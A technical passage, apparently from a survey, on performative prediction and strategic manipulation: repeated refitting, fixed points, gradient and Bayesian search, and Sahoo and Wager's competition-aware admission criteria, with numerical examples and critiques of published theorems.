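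This bound is reassuring when agents respond weakly, but it can be too loose to be informative. Miller and colleagues prove this with the example described earlier, in which every data point equals εβ. With μ = L = 1, ε = 0.6 and β between −1 and 1, each refit multiplies β by 0.6. A planner who starts at the optimum β = 1 moves to 0.6, then 0.36, and converges to 0, the worst rule available. The theorem's conditions hold, since ε is below μ/L. The theorem guarantees only that this limit is within 1.2 of the optimum, but every permitted rule is within 1 of zero, so the bound excludes none of them. The loss from refitting grows without limit as the range of β widens.

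Refitting converges for ε up to μ/L, but the earlier guarantee of a convex loss requires ε below μ/(2L). When ε is between these values, the planner can't take quick convergence as evidence that the rule is good.

### When refitting goes round in circles

Refitting may also fail to settle on one rule. Suppose every always-buyer in COUPON can imitate a reluctant buyer for a few cents. If every item left in a cart earns a coupon, they all do so, and the average effect of a coupon on profit becomes negative. The planner then refits the rule and withdraws the coupons. Always-buyers go back to buying at once, so only reluctant buyers leave items in their carts, and the planner brings the coupons back at the next refit. Profit alternates between $4.375 and $5 per customer.

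Refitting similarly flips back and forth without converging in Munro's price-discrimination simulation. Munro reports average revenue losses of 48.21 for naive fitting, 24.45 for refitting and 0.25 for the perturbation experiment.

The earlier response formula helps explain the cycle. Suppose some customers value the product at 20 and would honestly report 15. Under the naive rule (p₀ = 2.5, p₁ = 0.5), they report anything from 15 down to −45, depending on their ability to manipulate. Reports are then almost useless as a guide to what customers would pay, so a refit sets p₁ close to zero and charges nearly everyone the same price. Customers now have little reason to manipulate, so their reports become informative again, and the next refit returns to something like the naive rule. Refitting loses about half as much as naive fitting, as we would expect if the seller did badly only in every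 other round.

The exact size of the naive loss is less informative, because revenue falls steeply near the naive rule. With γ uniformly distributed between 0 and 3, the customers just described bring in an average of 100 each at a uniform price of 10, but −30 under the naive rule. They would bring in an average of 53 if p₁ were 0.45 and p₀ were raised to keep the honest price at 10.

PREDICTION would cycle too if producers differed more. If γ ranged from 0 to about 8.7, its variance would be 6.25, and the weight would end up alternating between 0.2 and 0.8. The platform could stop the cycle by moving only halfway to each refitted weight. The weight would then settle at the fixed point, about 0.45, but the best weight would be about 0.37.

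Another remedy is to refit on all past data instead of the latest batch. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. No fixed point exists, and if the planner refits on only the latest data, the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 and are always wrong. If the planner refits on all past data, the predictions approach one half, where the squared error is 0.25, the lowest possible in this example.

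Farina and Perdomo prove that a planner can approximately reach a fixed point by randomising. The planner runs a learning algorithm that has no regret, meaning that its average loss ends up no higher than that of the best single rule in hindsight, and then draws a rule at random from those the algorithm has used. No single rule would do much better on the data that this random choice produces. The result holds however people respond. By contrast, when εL/μ is well above 1, finding a single stable rule is PPAD-hard in general, which suggests that no efficient method exists. Randomising makes a fixed point easier to reach but doesn't make it optimal. In the example from Miller and colleagues, always choosing the worst rule still counts as stable.

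A third remedy is to penalise large predictions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and displays it more prominently if the prediction is high. Suppose the average watch time is 1 + 1.5f minutes when the prediction is f. Refitting from f = 0 gives predictions of 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on, which grow without limit. If the platform adds f² to the squared error, each refitted prediction is half the observed watch time. The predictions are then 0.5, 0.875, 1.16 and so on, converging to 2.

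The actual watch time is 4 minutes by then, so the predictions are stable but far too low. They can still be useful for ranking. If the feedback is equally strong for every video, predictions end up proportional to the part of watch time that doesn't depend on the model.

Hardt also shows that a planner can calculate the strength of the feedback from three successive predictions. In the example, the prediction rises by 0.5 and then by 0.375. The second rise is 0.75 times the first, and multiplying by 2 to undo the penalty gives a feedback strength of 1.5. This works because each refit changes the rule. But the calculation assumes that the average outcome for given features is a fixed amount plus a multiple of the prediction. That assumption fails in PREDICTION, where manipulation changes the quality that a given click-through rate indicates.

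### Is every fixed point suboptimal?

Theorem 3 in the February 2021 version of Munro's paper states that, under certain monotonicity assumptions, a fixed point of refitting is never the best rule. The proof supposes that some rule is both. Its direct effect is zero because it is a fixed point, and the sum of its two effects is zero because it is optimal. The indirect effect must then be zero as well:

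E[ m · (∂x/∂β)(∂w/∂x) ] = 0

From this, Munro concludes that the average of (∂x/∂β)(∂w/∂x) is zero, which contradicts the monotonicity assumptions. But this step drops m, as noted earlier. Since m can be positive for some agents and negative for others, the average weighted by m can be zero even if every agent responds in the same direction.

PREDICTION with the same γ for every producer is therefore a counterexample to the theorem. Starting from the naive rule, the platform reaches the best rule after one refit, and further refits don't change it.

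A fixed point can also be optimal at the edge of the permitted range, where the two effects needn't be zero. In the product-upgrade example, refitting leads the firm to make the offer to everyone who has completed the course. This is the best rule, even though both effects are positive there.

In a corrected version of the theorem, a fixed point inside the permitted range would be suboptimal if the average weighted by m isn't zero. So the planner has to know whether the people who respond most are also the ones whose treatment is already too high or too low, not just that people respond. In PREDICTION, they are the same people when γ varies.

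### Why manipulable data should get less weight

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies the model behind PREDICTION. Each agent has a natural action (Z in PREDICTION) and a gaming ability γ, and the planner wants a linear allocation to match the natural action. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is positive but lower than the weight at any positive fixed point. When natural actions and gaming abilities are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, the naive weight is 1, the fixed point is about 0.68 and the best weight is about 0.59.

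Their explanation divides the planner's loss into two parts. Information loss is the error that would remain even if the planner made the best linear use of the reports. Misallocation loss is the extra error from using them any other way. At a fixed point, misallocation loss is at its minimum of zero, so a small change in the weight barely raises it. But lowering the weight reduces manipulation, which cuts information loss roughly in proportion to the change. The planner therefore does better with a weight at least slightly below the fixed point.

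In PREDICTION, lowering the weight from 0.875 to 0.805 reduces the information loss from 0.125 to 0.108 and raises the misallocation loss from zero to 0.009. (Both figures leave out the error of 1 from the part of quality that clicks never reveal.)

The planner has to commit to the lower weight. If the platform regressed quality on the reports that producers make under the best rule, it would get a weight of about 0.89, and using that weight would improve its predictions until producers responded. Frankel and Kartik note that competition can make such a commitment impossible. A bank that gave credit data less weight than seemed justified would lose out to its rivals, so they expect the fixed point to prevail in a market with many banks.

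The planner's loss at the fixed point comes entirely from differences in gaming ability. If gaming ability is uncorrelated with natural actions, the best weight is more than 79% of the fixed-point weight.

Staying at a fixed point can lose much more accuracy when the correlation is negative, as when sellers of poor products buy the most fake reviews. Frankel and Kartik show that, with a correlation close to −1 and a particular strength of manipulation, the best rule is almost perfect while the only fixed point is almost no better than ignoring the data. The best weight is close to 2, because manipulation shrinks the differences between agents and the planner has to magnify them again. At the fixed point, where the weight is close to 4, manipulation makes all the reports nearly the same.

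The result can also reverse if the planner has other aims. A college might value the ability to prepare for a test (gaming ability) as well as the aptitude the test should measure. When abilities and aptitudes are uncorrelated and the manipulation parameter m in Frankel and Kartik's model is 1, the best weight is above the fixed point if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of the college's concern. A planner who wants people to make more effort may also prefer a higher weight, while one who cares about the costs of manipulation has a further reason to choose a lower weight.

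The best choice can also lie above the fixed point when predictions help to make themselves true. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose probability of heads is ½ + (c + εβ)X, where X is −1 or 1, and a planner who predicts ½ + βX. With c = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, refitting settles at β = c/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.222, but the best choice is β = c/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. A larger β makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict, whereas in PREDICTION a higher weight makes quality harder to predict.

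## How can the planner search when there may be several optima?

Without concavity, gradient ascent still leads to a place where the objective is nearly flat. Suppose the gradient of Π changes by at most C per unit of distance, and the planner knows the exact gradient and uses a step size of 1/C. Each step then raises the objective by at least ‖∇Π‖²/(2C). The total rise can't exceed G, the gap between the starting rule and the best one, so after T steps at least one of the rules visited satisfies

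‖∇Π‖² ≤ 2CG/T

A rule with a zero gradient is a stationary point. It may be the best rule, but it may also be a lower local maximum or a saddle point, which is a maximum in some directions and a minimum in others.

The step sizes in the February 2021 version of Munro's paper suit a strongly concave objective and work slowly when the objective isn't strongly concave. They shrink like 1/t, so their sum over T steps grows only like log T, and the bound on ‖∇Π‖² shrinks like 1/log T. Halving the bound can require increasing the number of steps from 100 to 10,000.

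Strategic behaviour can easily create a saddle point. Suppose an agency runs a job programme through two equally large offices, A and B. At each office, half of the applicants gain 5 from the programme and half lose 5. Only those who gain will switch offices for a better chance of a place. If the offices' treatment probabilities differ by D, a share D/2 of the applicants who gain at the less favoured office move to the other one. The average benefit per applicant is then 0.625D². The agency has staff for half of all applicants, and treating a share s costs it 4(s − ½)².

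If both offices treat with probability one half, the gradient is zero. This is a saddle point: raising or lowering both probabilities together reduces the payoff, but moving them apart increases it, and treating everyone at one office and no one at the other earns about 0.56. Exact gradient ascent that starts at the saddle point would stay there. The perturbation experiment would probably leave it, because a noisy gradient estimate would move D slightly away from zero and later steps would then move it further.

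Noise helps less at a local maximum. In the two-peak version of COUPON, suppose 40% of always-buyers start to imitate just above a = 0.4, so that a = 1 is best. With perturbations of h = 0.1, the estimated slope is negative from about a = 0.30 to a = 0.50, because some customers face a probability above 0.4 and imitate. The firm would settle near 0.30, where coupons add $0.57 per customer, compared with $0.875 at a = 1.

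Some results for non-convex losses don't guarantee even a stationary point of the actual objective. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe work by Li and Wai in which the planner repeatedly updates a model on the latest data and reaches a point where the direct effect is small but the indirect effect can still be large. Liu and colleagues aim for a stationary point of the actual objective, using a method without derivatives.

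### What restarts can show

The planner can run gradient ascent from several starting points and keep the best result. If two runs end at different peaks, the objective has more than one local maximum. There may be other peaks even if every run ends at the same one.

In the 40% example, exact gradient ascent reaches the better peak from any start above 0.404, so five random starts would miss it with a probability of only about 1%. But the planner doesn't know what share of starting points leads to each peak. If ten random starts all end at the same place, the planner can be 95% confident only that the starts leading elsewhere make up less than about 26% of the range, and any peaks they lead to could still be higher.

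More parameters make this harder. If the search reaches a peak only when each of ten parameters starts in the correct half of its range, then on average only one random starting point in 1,024 leads there. Each restart also requires another series of experiments on real people, and many of those experiments will use poor rules.

### Why Munro replaced the gradient

In the March 2022 version, Munro gives two reasons for using a global search. A planner can't easily verify concavity, and the search should take few periods because trying a rule requires engineering work from the platform and time for customers to adjust.

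The replacement is Bayesian optimisation, which machine-learning researchers often use to tune the settings of a model. The planner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over what the objective might look like, and updates it after each trial. Munro uses a Gaussian process, under which the objective's values at any finite set of rules are jointly normal. A kernel k(δ, δ′) gives the prior covariance between the values at two rules. Munro's simulation uses the squared exponential kernel,

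k(δ, δ′) = v · exp( −‖δ − δ′‖² / (2ℓ²) )

where v is the prior variance and ℓ is a length scale. Rules much closer together than ℓ should have nearly the same value, while a trial of one rule says little about rules several ℓ away.

Each period t goes as follows:

1. The planner chooses the rule δ_t with the highest upper confidence bound, m(δ) + √α_t · sd(δ), where m and sd are the current mean and standard deviation for the objective at δ.
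2. All n agents in the period face this one rule, so that they can learn about it together.
3. The planner records the average outcome, which equals Π(δ_t) plus noise.
4. The planner updates m and sd for every rule, including untried ones.

For the update, let K be the matrix of prior covariances between the rules tried so far, k(δ) the list of their covariances with δ, y the observed averages and σ² the noise variance. With a prior mean m₀,

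m(δ) = m₀ + k(δ)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m₀)

sd(δ)² = v − k(δ)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(δ)

(Both of Munro's later versions omit the inverse in these formulas.)

The upper confidence bound favours rules that look good and rules about which the planner knows little. A larger α_t means more exploration.

Suppose the firm in the 40% example starts with a prior mean of $5.25, a prior standard deviation of $0.50 and a length scale of 0.2, and each period's average has a noise of $0.10. It tries a coupon probability of a = 0.4 and observes $5.75. Its estimate at a = 0.4 becomes $5.73, give or take $0.10, but its estimate at a = 1 remains about $5.25, give or take $0.50. With √α = 2, the upper bound is highest about 0.25 away from a = 0.4, so the firm next tries about 0.15 or 0.65.

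### The regret bound and its assumptions

Regret is the total shortfall from always using the best rule:

R_T = Σ [Π(δ*) − Π(δ_t)], summed over T periods

Munro relies on a theorem by Niranjan Srinivas and colleagues. With the squared exponential kernel and a suitable choice of α_t, regret is of order

√( T (log T)^(d+1) )

where d is the number of possible reports, each with its own treatment probability. Regret grows more slowly than T, so average regret per period goes to zero. The planner therefore gets close to the global optimum, with no assumption of concavity.

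The bound on average regret depends heavily on the number of reports, d. Leaving out constants, the bound after T periods is √((log T)^(d+1)/T), which starts to fall only once T exceeds e^(d+1). That takes about 20 periods with two reports and about 60,000 with ten, or more than 1,100 years if each period lasts a week. With ten reports, the theorem therefore gives a planner no useful assurance, though the search may do much better than its bound.

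The theorem also assumes that the objective is a draw from the prior. Draws from a Gaussian process with this kernel are infinitely differentiable, a much stronger condition than the smoothness Munro needs elsewhere in the paper. Even COUPON does not meet this condition, because the squared term in its profit disappears once b exceeds a, so the second derivative jumps at b = a.

A jump in the second derivative probably does little harm in practice, but a steep fall can. In the 40% example, suppose the firm tries a = 0.40 and a = 0.42 and observes the true averages, $5.75 and $5.37. Under its prior, such close rules should earn almost the same, so the firm treats most of the difference as noise and estimates $5.57 and $5.53. If 46% of always-buyers had the low costs, a = 0.4 would be the best rule, and this smoothing could hide it. A shorter length scale would help, but the firm would learn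 less from each trial and need more of them.

### The mathematics question

Munro based a test of the algorithm on a survey of Mechanical Turk workers. The first question asked how much they liked mathematics, on a scale from 1 to 5, and those who chose 4 or 5 count as liking it. The last question was optional and asked for a solution of 2x² − 5x = 3 (either 3 or −0.5). In the first wave, workers got 10 cents whether or not they answered the optional question. In the second, a correct answer also earned a bonus of 1 dollar. Each wave had 316 respondents.

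| Share who answered correctly | No bonus | 1 dollar bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dislike mathematics | 29% | 48% |
| Like mathematics | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone | 41% | 60% |

The increases in the two groups are about 3.7 and 2.9 standard errors, so the bonus clearly changed behaviour. Munro notes in the final version that the increase was larger among those who dislike mathematics, but the difference is only 3 percentage points, with a standard error of nearly 8, so we can't tell from the data which group responded more.

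It's also unclear whether the bonus made a correct answer less informative. In both waves, about 59% of those who answered correctly liked mathematics. That figure stayed the same partly because more people said they liked mathematics in the second wave (49%, compared with 43% in the first). If 46% had said so in each wave, the figure would have fallen from 62% to 56%.

### From the survey to a simulation

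Munro then imagines a planner who wants to give the bonus to people who like mathematics but sees only whether they solve the equation. The survey supplies the answers under two rules, no bonus and a certain bonus. Munro assumes the rest:

- Treating someone who likes mathematics is worth 5 to the planner, and treating someone who dislikes it is worth −6.
- The bonus is worth exactly 1 dollar to everyone.
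- Some people always solve the equation, while the others have a cost of solving it that is uniform between zero and a maximum, which differs between the two groups.
- The mix of types is the same in both waves.

In the final version, the best rule gives the bonus with probability 0.66 (0.644 in the March 2022 version) for a correct answer and never otherwise. The rounded estimates printed in the final version imply about 0.70. Rounding can explain the gap, because lowering the share who like mathematics from 46% to 45.5% would reduce the probability to 0.63.

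The assumption of uniform costs matters more. The survey never offered a bonus probability between 0 and 1, so we can't tell from it how many people would solve the equation for a 66% chance. Its data would also fit a population in which everyone who responded to the dollar would have responded to a few cents. In that population, lowering the probability would discourage almost nobody, and the best rule would give the bonus for every correct answer.

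In the simulation, 2,000 agents arrive in each of 500 periods, and the planner knows nothing about the model behind their behaviour. Regret per period, averaged over 50 repetitions, falls quickly towards zero. This shows the algorithm can find a good rule without a behavioural model. However, the simulation doesn't test the search on a problem with several peaks, because the objective is concave.

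Low regret is also weak evidence that the algorithm found the probability of 0.66. Under the estimated model, always rewarding a correct answer earns only about 0.02 less per person than the best rule, while giving everyone the bonus earns about 1.06 less. Most of the early fall in regret could therefore come from learning not to reward wrong answers. The noise in one period's average is 0.07 to 0.09, so reliably detecting the difference between probabilities of 0.66 and 1 by comparing them directly would take roughly 100 periods of each.

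### Ruling out rules without trying them

Munro's search uses only the average outcome from each period. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, also search without assuming convexity, but they use the individual data too. After deploying a rule r, a planner who makes predictions can calculate how any other rule β would have done on the same data. In the earlier notation, this is Λ(r, β). The actual loss of β differs from it only because people would respond to β instead of r, so

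|Λ(β, β) − Λ(r, β)| ≤ L_z ε ‖β − r‖

where ε again limits how far the data move and L_z how much that changes the loss. If the lowest possible loss of β is higher than the highest possible loss of some other rule, the planner can discard β without trying it.

The idea carries over to COUPON. Suppose the firm tries a = 0.75 and finds that coupons add $0.703 per customer. Since a quarter of the customers with items in their carts get no coupon, the firm can estimate the effect of a coupon and work out that, with the same reports, a probability of a would add 0.9375a. Suppose it also knows that raising or lowering a by 0.1 changes the reports of at most 5% of all customers. (The true figure is 2.5%.) For a below 0.75, coupons can then add at most

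a[0.9375 + 2.5(0.75 − a)]

This is less than $0.703 whenever a is below 0.375, so one trial rules out all those probabilities. If the firm knew only the profit at a = 0.75 and a limit on the slope of profit, it couldn't rule out any of them, because profit might rise in either direction.

Jagadeesan and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that works in phases. In each phase, the planner spreads trials over the rules still in contention, discards those that can't be optimal, and then halves the error tolerance for the next phase. After T deployments, the final rule's shortfall is of order T^(−1/(d+2)), where d is at most the number of parameters and is smaller when few rules are close to optimal. Halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many deployments when d is 2 and 4,096 times as many when d is 10. When people barely respond, however, regret grows only like √T, even if the loss is a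 very irregular function of the parameters.

The planner has to know L_z and ε beforehand. If it uses a value that is too low, it can discard the best rule, but a safe value may be too high to be useful. In the 40% example, a fifth of all customers start to imitate as a rises by 0.004. With a limit high enough to allow for this, the firm could rule out almost nothing after a trial at 0.75.

The planner can search much faster if it knows more about how agents respond. If the rule shifts everyone's data by the same linear function of the parameters, the planner can estimate that function and extrapolate to parameters it hasn't tried. Regret is then of order √T, however many local optima the loss has. PREDICTION meets this condition only if every producer has the same γ.

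### Policy gradients for repeated decisions

Recent work extends these questions to reinforcement learning, where a policy makes a series of decisions and each decision may affect the next situation. In performative reinforcement learning, the rewards and the chances of moving between situations also depend on the policy in use.

Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derive the gradient for this problem. One part is the usual policy gradient, which holds the environment fixed. The other parts come from changes in the transition probabilities and in the rewards. This split resembles the one between direct and indirect effects. To compute the gradient, the planner needs to know how the transitions and rewards change with the policy. The perturbation experiment doesn't require this knowledge.

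The paper states that its method converges to optimal policies, but the theorems allow an error that never disappears. In the case the paper works out in most detail, this error can be as large as the highest total reward any policy could earn. For example, if each reward is between −1 and 1 and a reward one period later counts 90% as much, no policy can earn more than 10 in total. The guarantee allows a shortfall of 10, so any policy with a total reward of zero or more meets it. A simulation in a small grid world is better evidence for the method, which reached a total reward of about 18 while a version of repeated refitting stayed near zero.

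In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) give a condition under which every stationary point is an optimal policy, even though the objective isn't concave. They add a bonus for choosing actions at random, with weight λ, and prove that the condition holds if λ is large enough relative to how strongly the environment responds to the policy. A planner can then estimate the gradient from pairs of slightly different policies and reach the optimum in polynomial time.

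The bonus for randomness changes which policy is optimal, and the weight it needs, λ, can be very large. Suppose there are ten situations, two possible actions and the same discounting. Suppose also that only rewards respond to the policy, that they do so linearly, and that changing the policy by one unit changes them by at most 0.01. By Chen and Huang's formula, λ must then be at least 566. The bonus could be worth up to 392 per period, while the reward is at most 1, so the optimal policy would choose each action with probability close to one half.

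## What changes when agents compete for limited places?

In the models so far, one agent's report does not affect another agent's treatment. But when a college has a fixed number of places, an applicant who raises their test score may push someone else out. Sahoo and Wager model this kind of competition and extend the gradient method to it.

### How the college sets the threshold

The college scores each applicant by a weighted sum β·X of test scores and grades. Sahoo and Wager call the weights β the selection criterion. Only the ranking matters, so doubling every weight would change nothing, and the model fixes the length of β at 1. The college keeps β the same from year to year and admits a share 1 − q of applicants. Each year goes as follows:

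1. New applicants learn the criterion and last year's admission threshold, s.
2. Each applicant decides how far to change their scores and grades, weighing the cost against the chance of beating s. Random noise then affects the result.
3. The college sets this year's threshold, r, so that exactly a share 1 − q of applicants score above it.
4. The college observes an outcome Y for each applicant, such as the number of months they spend enrolled.

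The policy value V(β, s, r) is the average outcome under policy β when applicants respond to threshold s and the college applies threshold r. A threshold is an equilibrium for β if applicants who respond to it produce the same threshold. If s(β) is the equilibrium threshold, the college wants the β that maximises V(β, s(β), s(β)).

Applicants in this model look only at last year's threshold. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (2025) instead studies a contest in Nash equilibrium, where each agent responds optimally to what the others are doing now. The two approaches differ in how the threshold settles, but they agree once it has, because last year's threshold is then the same as this year's and no single applicant in a large population can move it.

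### Does the threshold settle?

Sahoo and Wager show that the earlier condition for a smooth response, σ² > 0.242/k, also ensures that each criterion has exactly one equilibrium threshold, which changes smoothly with the criterion. Here k is the smallest curvature of any applicant's cost. If the variance σ² is more than twice 0.242/k, the yearly process converges to the equilibrium from any starting threshold. The proofs also assume that each applicant's best report is strictly inside the allowed range and that there are finitely many types of applicant, though Sahoo and Wager expect they could relax the second assumption.

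There is only one equilibrium because, when applicants respond to a threshold s, the share who score below s rises steadily with s. If s rises by one point, each applicant's intended score rises by less than one point or falls, so everyone ends up further behind the threshold or less far ahead of it. The share goes from zero to one, because nobody changes their score when the threshold is extremely low or extremely high. It therefore equals q at exactly one threshold.

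Convergence needs more noise, because applicants can overreact. Suppose every applicant is like the one in the earlier example, with an original score of 3 and variance limits of 1.21 and 2.42, so their scores differ only because of noise.

| Noise variance | Share admitted | What happens to the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 50% | no equilibrium: it goes 3.00, 3.87, 4.56, 5.12, 5.59, then back to 3.00 |
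| 1.5 | 30% | one equilibrium at 5.06, but it ends up alternating between about 4.45 and 5.26 |
| 3 | 30% | it settles at 4.91 |

With little noise, applicants aim slightly above last year's threshold, so the threshold climbs until the effort is no longer worthwhile. Everyone then gives up at once, and the climb starts again. With a noise variance of 1.5, a high threshold discourages so much effort that the next year's threshold is low, which encourages effort again.

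With a variance of 3, each applicant raises their score by 1.00 at a cost of 0.10 and has a 30% chance of admission, the same as if nobody had raised their score. More generally, Sahoo and Wager cite a result by Lydia Liu and colleagues that if everyone is equally able to change their scores, effort doesn't change the ranking. Competition then wastes the applicants' effort, and the college admits the same people. Sahoo and Wager let ability vary, so effort can change the ranking.

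The stronger noise condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. The effect of last year's threshold on this year's is a weighted average of the applicants' individual responses, so the process can converge even if some applicants overreact.

With a finite number of applicants, the threshold never settles completely, because the applicants differ each year. In the example with a variance of 3, the threshold varies around 4.91 with a standard deviation of about 0.08 with 1,000 applicants a year and 0.0025 with a million. Sahoo and Wager prove that, after enough years and with enough applicants, the threshold is close to the equilibrium with high probability.

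### A unique equilibrium is not a unique optimum

These results say that each criterion leads to one threshold. They don't say that only one criterion is best.

Suppose 30% of applicants are maths specialists, who score 5 in maths and 3 in languages. Another 30% are language specialists, who score 3 in maths and 5 in languages, and the remaining 40% are all-rounders, who score 4.4 in both. The college has places for 30% of applicants and doesn't use negative weights. It gains 1 from each specialist it admits and nothing from an all-rounder. Raising a score by d costs any applicant 10d², and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, so both noise conditions hold and every criterion has a unique, stable threshold.

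If the college weights the subjects equally, all-rounders get about 99% of the places. If it puts all the weight on maths, maths specialists get about 92% of them. Putting all the weight on languages works equally well, so the college has two best criteria, and equal weighting is the worst choice between them. If language specialists were worth only 0.8, the language criterion would be only a local optimum, and a gradient search that started near it would stop there.

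Sahoo and Wager don't claim that the best criterion is unique. For formal results on gradient-based learning, they refer to Wager and Xu, whose convergence theorem requires a strongly concave objective. With two weights, the possible criteria form a circle, and an objective can't be strongly concave all the way round a circle because it has to return to its starting value. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a search over all criteria, though it might apply close to a good one.

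Sahoo and Wager give an example small enough that they can check every criterion. Each applicant has two features, and the college admits 30% of applicants and wants those whose first feature was originally high. Half the applicants are "naturals", who start with high values of both features and find both hard to change. The rest are "gamers", who start lower but can change the first feature easily. If the college uses only the first feature, naturals get 35% of the places. Under the best criterion, which weights the features 0.345 and 0.938, they get 69%. The gradient method found this criterion in all ten trials, but every trial started from the same criterion, so the trials don't show what would happen from other starting points.

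### How the threshold enters the gradient

A change in β affects V(β, s(β), s(β)) directly and by moving the threshold. By the chain rule, the gradient is

∂V/∂β + (∂V/∂s + ∂V/∂r) · ∂s/∂β

Sahoo and Wager call ∂V/∂β the model gradient and the rest the equilibrium gradient. This is not the earlier split into direct and indirect effects, because each part contains both kinds of effect:

| What changes | With reports fixed | Through reports |
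| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights, at the old threshold (model gradient) | the college ranks the same applicants differently | applicants put more effort into what now counts for more |
| The threshold (equilibrium gradient) | applicants near the threshold get in or miss out | applicants try harder or give up |

If the college had no capacity limit, a change in the weights wouldn't move the threshold, and the model gradient would be the whole gradient. (The terms can be confusing. In *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, "indirect effect" means an effect that runs through the market price, so it corresponds more closely to the equilibrium gradient here.)

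To find how far the threshold moves, let A(β, s, r) be the share of applicants who score above r when they respond to β and s. At equilibrium this share always equals 1 − q, so its total change is zero:

∂A/∂β + (∂A/∂s + ∂A/∂r) · ∂s/∂β = 0

Raising r by a small amount removes applicants at the rate p, the density of scores at the threshold, so ∂A/∂r = −p. Solving gives

∂s/∂β = (∂A/∂β) / (p − ∂A/∂s)

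The numerator is the number of extra applicants who would pass the old threshold under the new weights. The denominator is the rate at which raising the threshold would reduce the number who pass, allowing for changes in effort.

Substituting this into the gradient gives a simpler form:

∂V/∂β − λ · ∂A/∂β

where λ is the average outcome that the college loses for each place it removes by raising the threshold. It plays the same role as the multipliers in the KKT conditions. Suppose a slightly higher weight on grades would bring in extra applicants equal to 2% of the pool, each worth 6 to the college. At the old threshold, this adds 0.12 to the average outcome. But the college has no extra places, so the threshold rises until 2% of the pool drops out. If those applicants are worth 7 each, the college loses 0.14 and ends up 0.02 worse off. A college that followed the model gradient alone would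 raise the weight.

In the extreme case where a college values all applicants equally, its average outcome depends only on the number of places. The true gradient is therefore zero, and the equilibrium gradient exactly cancels the model gradient.

### Estimating both parts

The basic perturbation experiment would estimate only the model gradient. If half the applicants get a slightly higher weight on grades and the other half a slightly lower one, the threshold hardly moves, whereas a higher weight for everyone would move it.

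Wager and Xu explain the same problem with an example from James Heckman and colleagues about college tuition. A trial that subsidises a few students doesn't affect graduates' wages, but a subsidy for everyone produces more graduates. This lowers the extra pay from a degree and so makes college less attractive. Heckman and colleagues describe a case where ignoring this effect would make the estimated change in enrolment wrong by an order of magnitude.

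One remedy is to experiment on whole groups that don't compete with each other. But Wager and Xu point out that a platform with 200 million customers has an effective sample of only 100 if it randomises across 100 countries. Sahoo and Wager instead still perturb the policy separately for each agent, and calculate how the threshold would move.

Each applicant gets a personal criterion, with every weight raised or lowered by a small amount b, and a personal threshold, also raised or lowered by b. The college can implement the personal threshold by telling the applicant in advance that it will subtract b from their score or add b to it. The coin tosses are independent and average zero, so in a large population the common threshold stays almost the same. The college then estimates each part of the formula:

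- **∂V/∂β**, by regressing outcomes on the changes in the criterion.
- **∂V/∂s + ∂V/∂r**, by regressing outcomes on the changes in the threshold. A personal threshold affects both what the applicant aims for and what the college applies, so one regression captures both effects.
- **∂A/∂β and ∂A/∂s**, by recording whether each applicant's score beats the common threshold before the college adds or subtracts b, then regressing this on the two sets of changes.
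- **p**, by taking the share of scores in a narrow band around the threshold and dividing it by the width of the band.

Sahoo and Wager prove that the estimated gradient converges in probability to the true one as the number of applicants n and the number of years both grow, provided the number of years grows more slowly than exponentially in n. They rely on the earlier assumptions about types and reports, and on the stronger noise condition, which ensures that the threshold settles. They also assume that average outcomes are bounded and vary continuously with applicants' original features and costs.

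The theorem guarantees that a suitable sequence of shrinking perturbations exists, but it doesn't give the size of b for a given n or the accuracy of the estimate. The equilibrium part is probably harder to estimate. In *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, which uses a similar design, the estimate of the effect through the market price always converges more slowly than the estimate of the direct effect.

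Time may be a bigger obstacle for a college. The threshold has to settle after each change in the criterion, and admissions produce only one new threshold a year. Even if it settled within a year, 50 gradient steps would take 50 years. Also, few colleges could tell two applicants that their grades will count differently. The method is better suited to a platform that makes many decisions a day than to the example of college admission.

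### A test with American school data

Sahoo and Wager test the method on simulated applicants based on the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988, which followed a representative sample of American eighth graders through school and beyond. They use four test scores and five average grades for each of 14,915 students.

The data don't show how students respond to admission rules, so Sahoo and Wager assume that test scores are easy to change, and equally easy for everyone. They assume that grades are harder to change, but less so for students of higher socioeconomic status. They treat the recorded scores and grades as best responses to a criterion with equal weights, and work backwards to each student's original values. They then group the students into eight representative types and simulate a college that admits 30% of applicants.

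They compare three methods:

- The **capacity-aware** method randomises admission among a million students, estimates how the benefit of admission varies with scores and grades, and ranks later applicants by this estimate. It ignores strategic behaviour.
- The **strategy-aware** method follows the model gradient, so it accounts for applicants' responses but not for the moving threshold.
- The **competition-aware** method follows the full gradient.

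The gradient methods run for 50 steps, starting from a random criterion, with a million simulated students at each step. The table gives the average outcome per applicant over ten trials, counting a rejected applicant's outcome as zero.

| What the college wants from the students it admits | Capacity-aware | Strategy-aware | Competition-aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months enrolled after school | 4.02 ± 0.06 | 5.10 ± 0.14 | 5.95 ± 0.21 |
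| High original test scores | 2.68 ± 0.21 | 2.65 ± 0.01 | 2.77 ± 0.01 |
| Low socioeconomic status | 1.63 ± 0.02 | 1.71 ± 0.01 | 2.71 ± 0.01 |

The college admits 30% of applicants, so the top row is equivalent to about 13, 17 and 20 months per admitted student. The full gradient outperforms the model gradient by 17%, 5% and 58% on the three goals. In another simulation, with ten features, the gain is only 0.5% (6.15 against 6.12), so the benefit of accounting for the threshold varies a lot.

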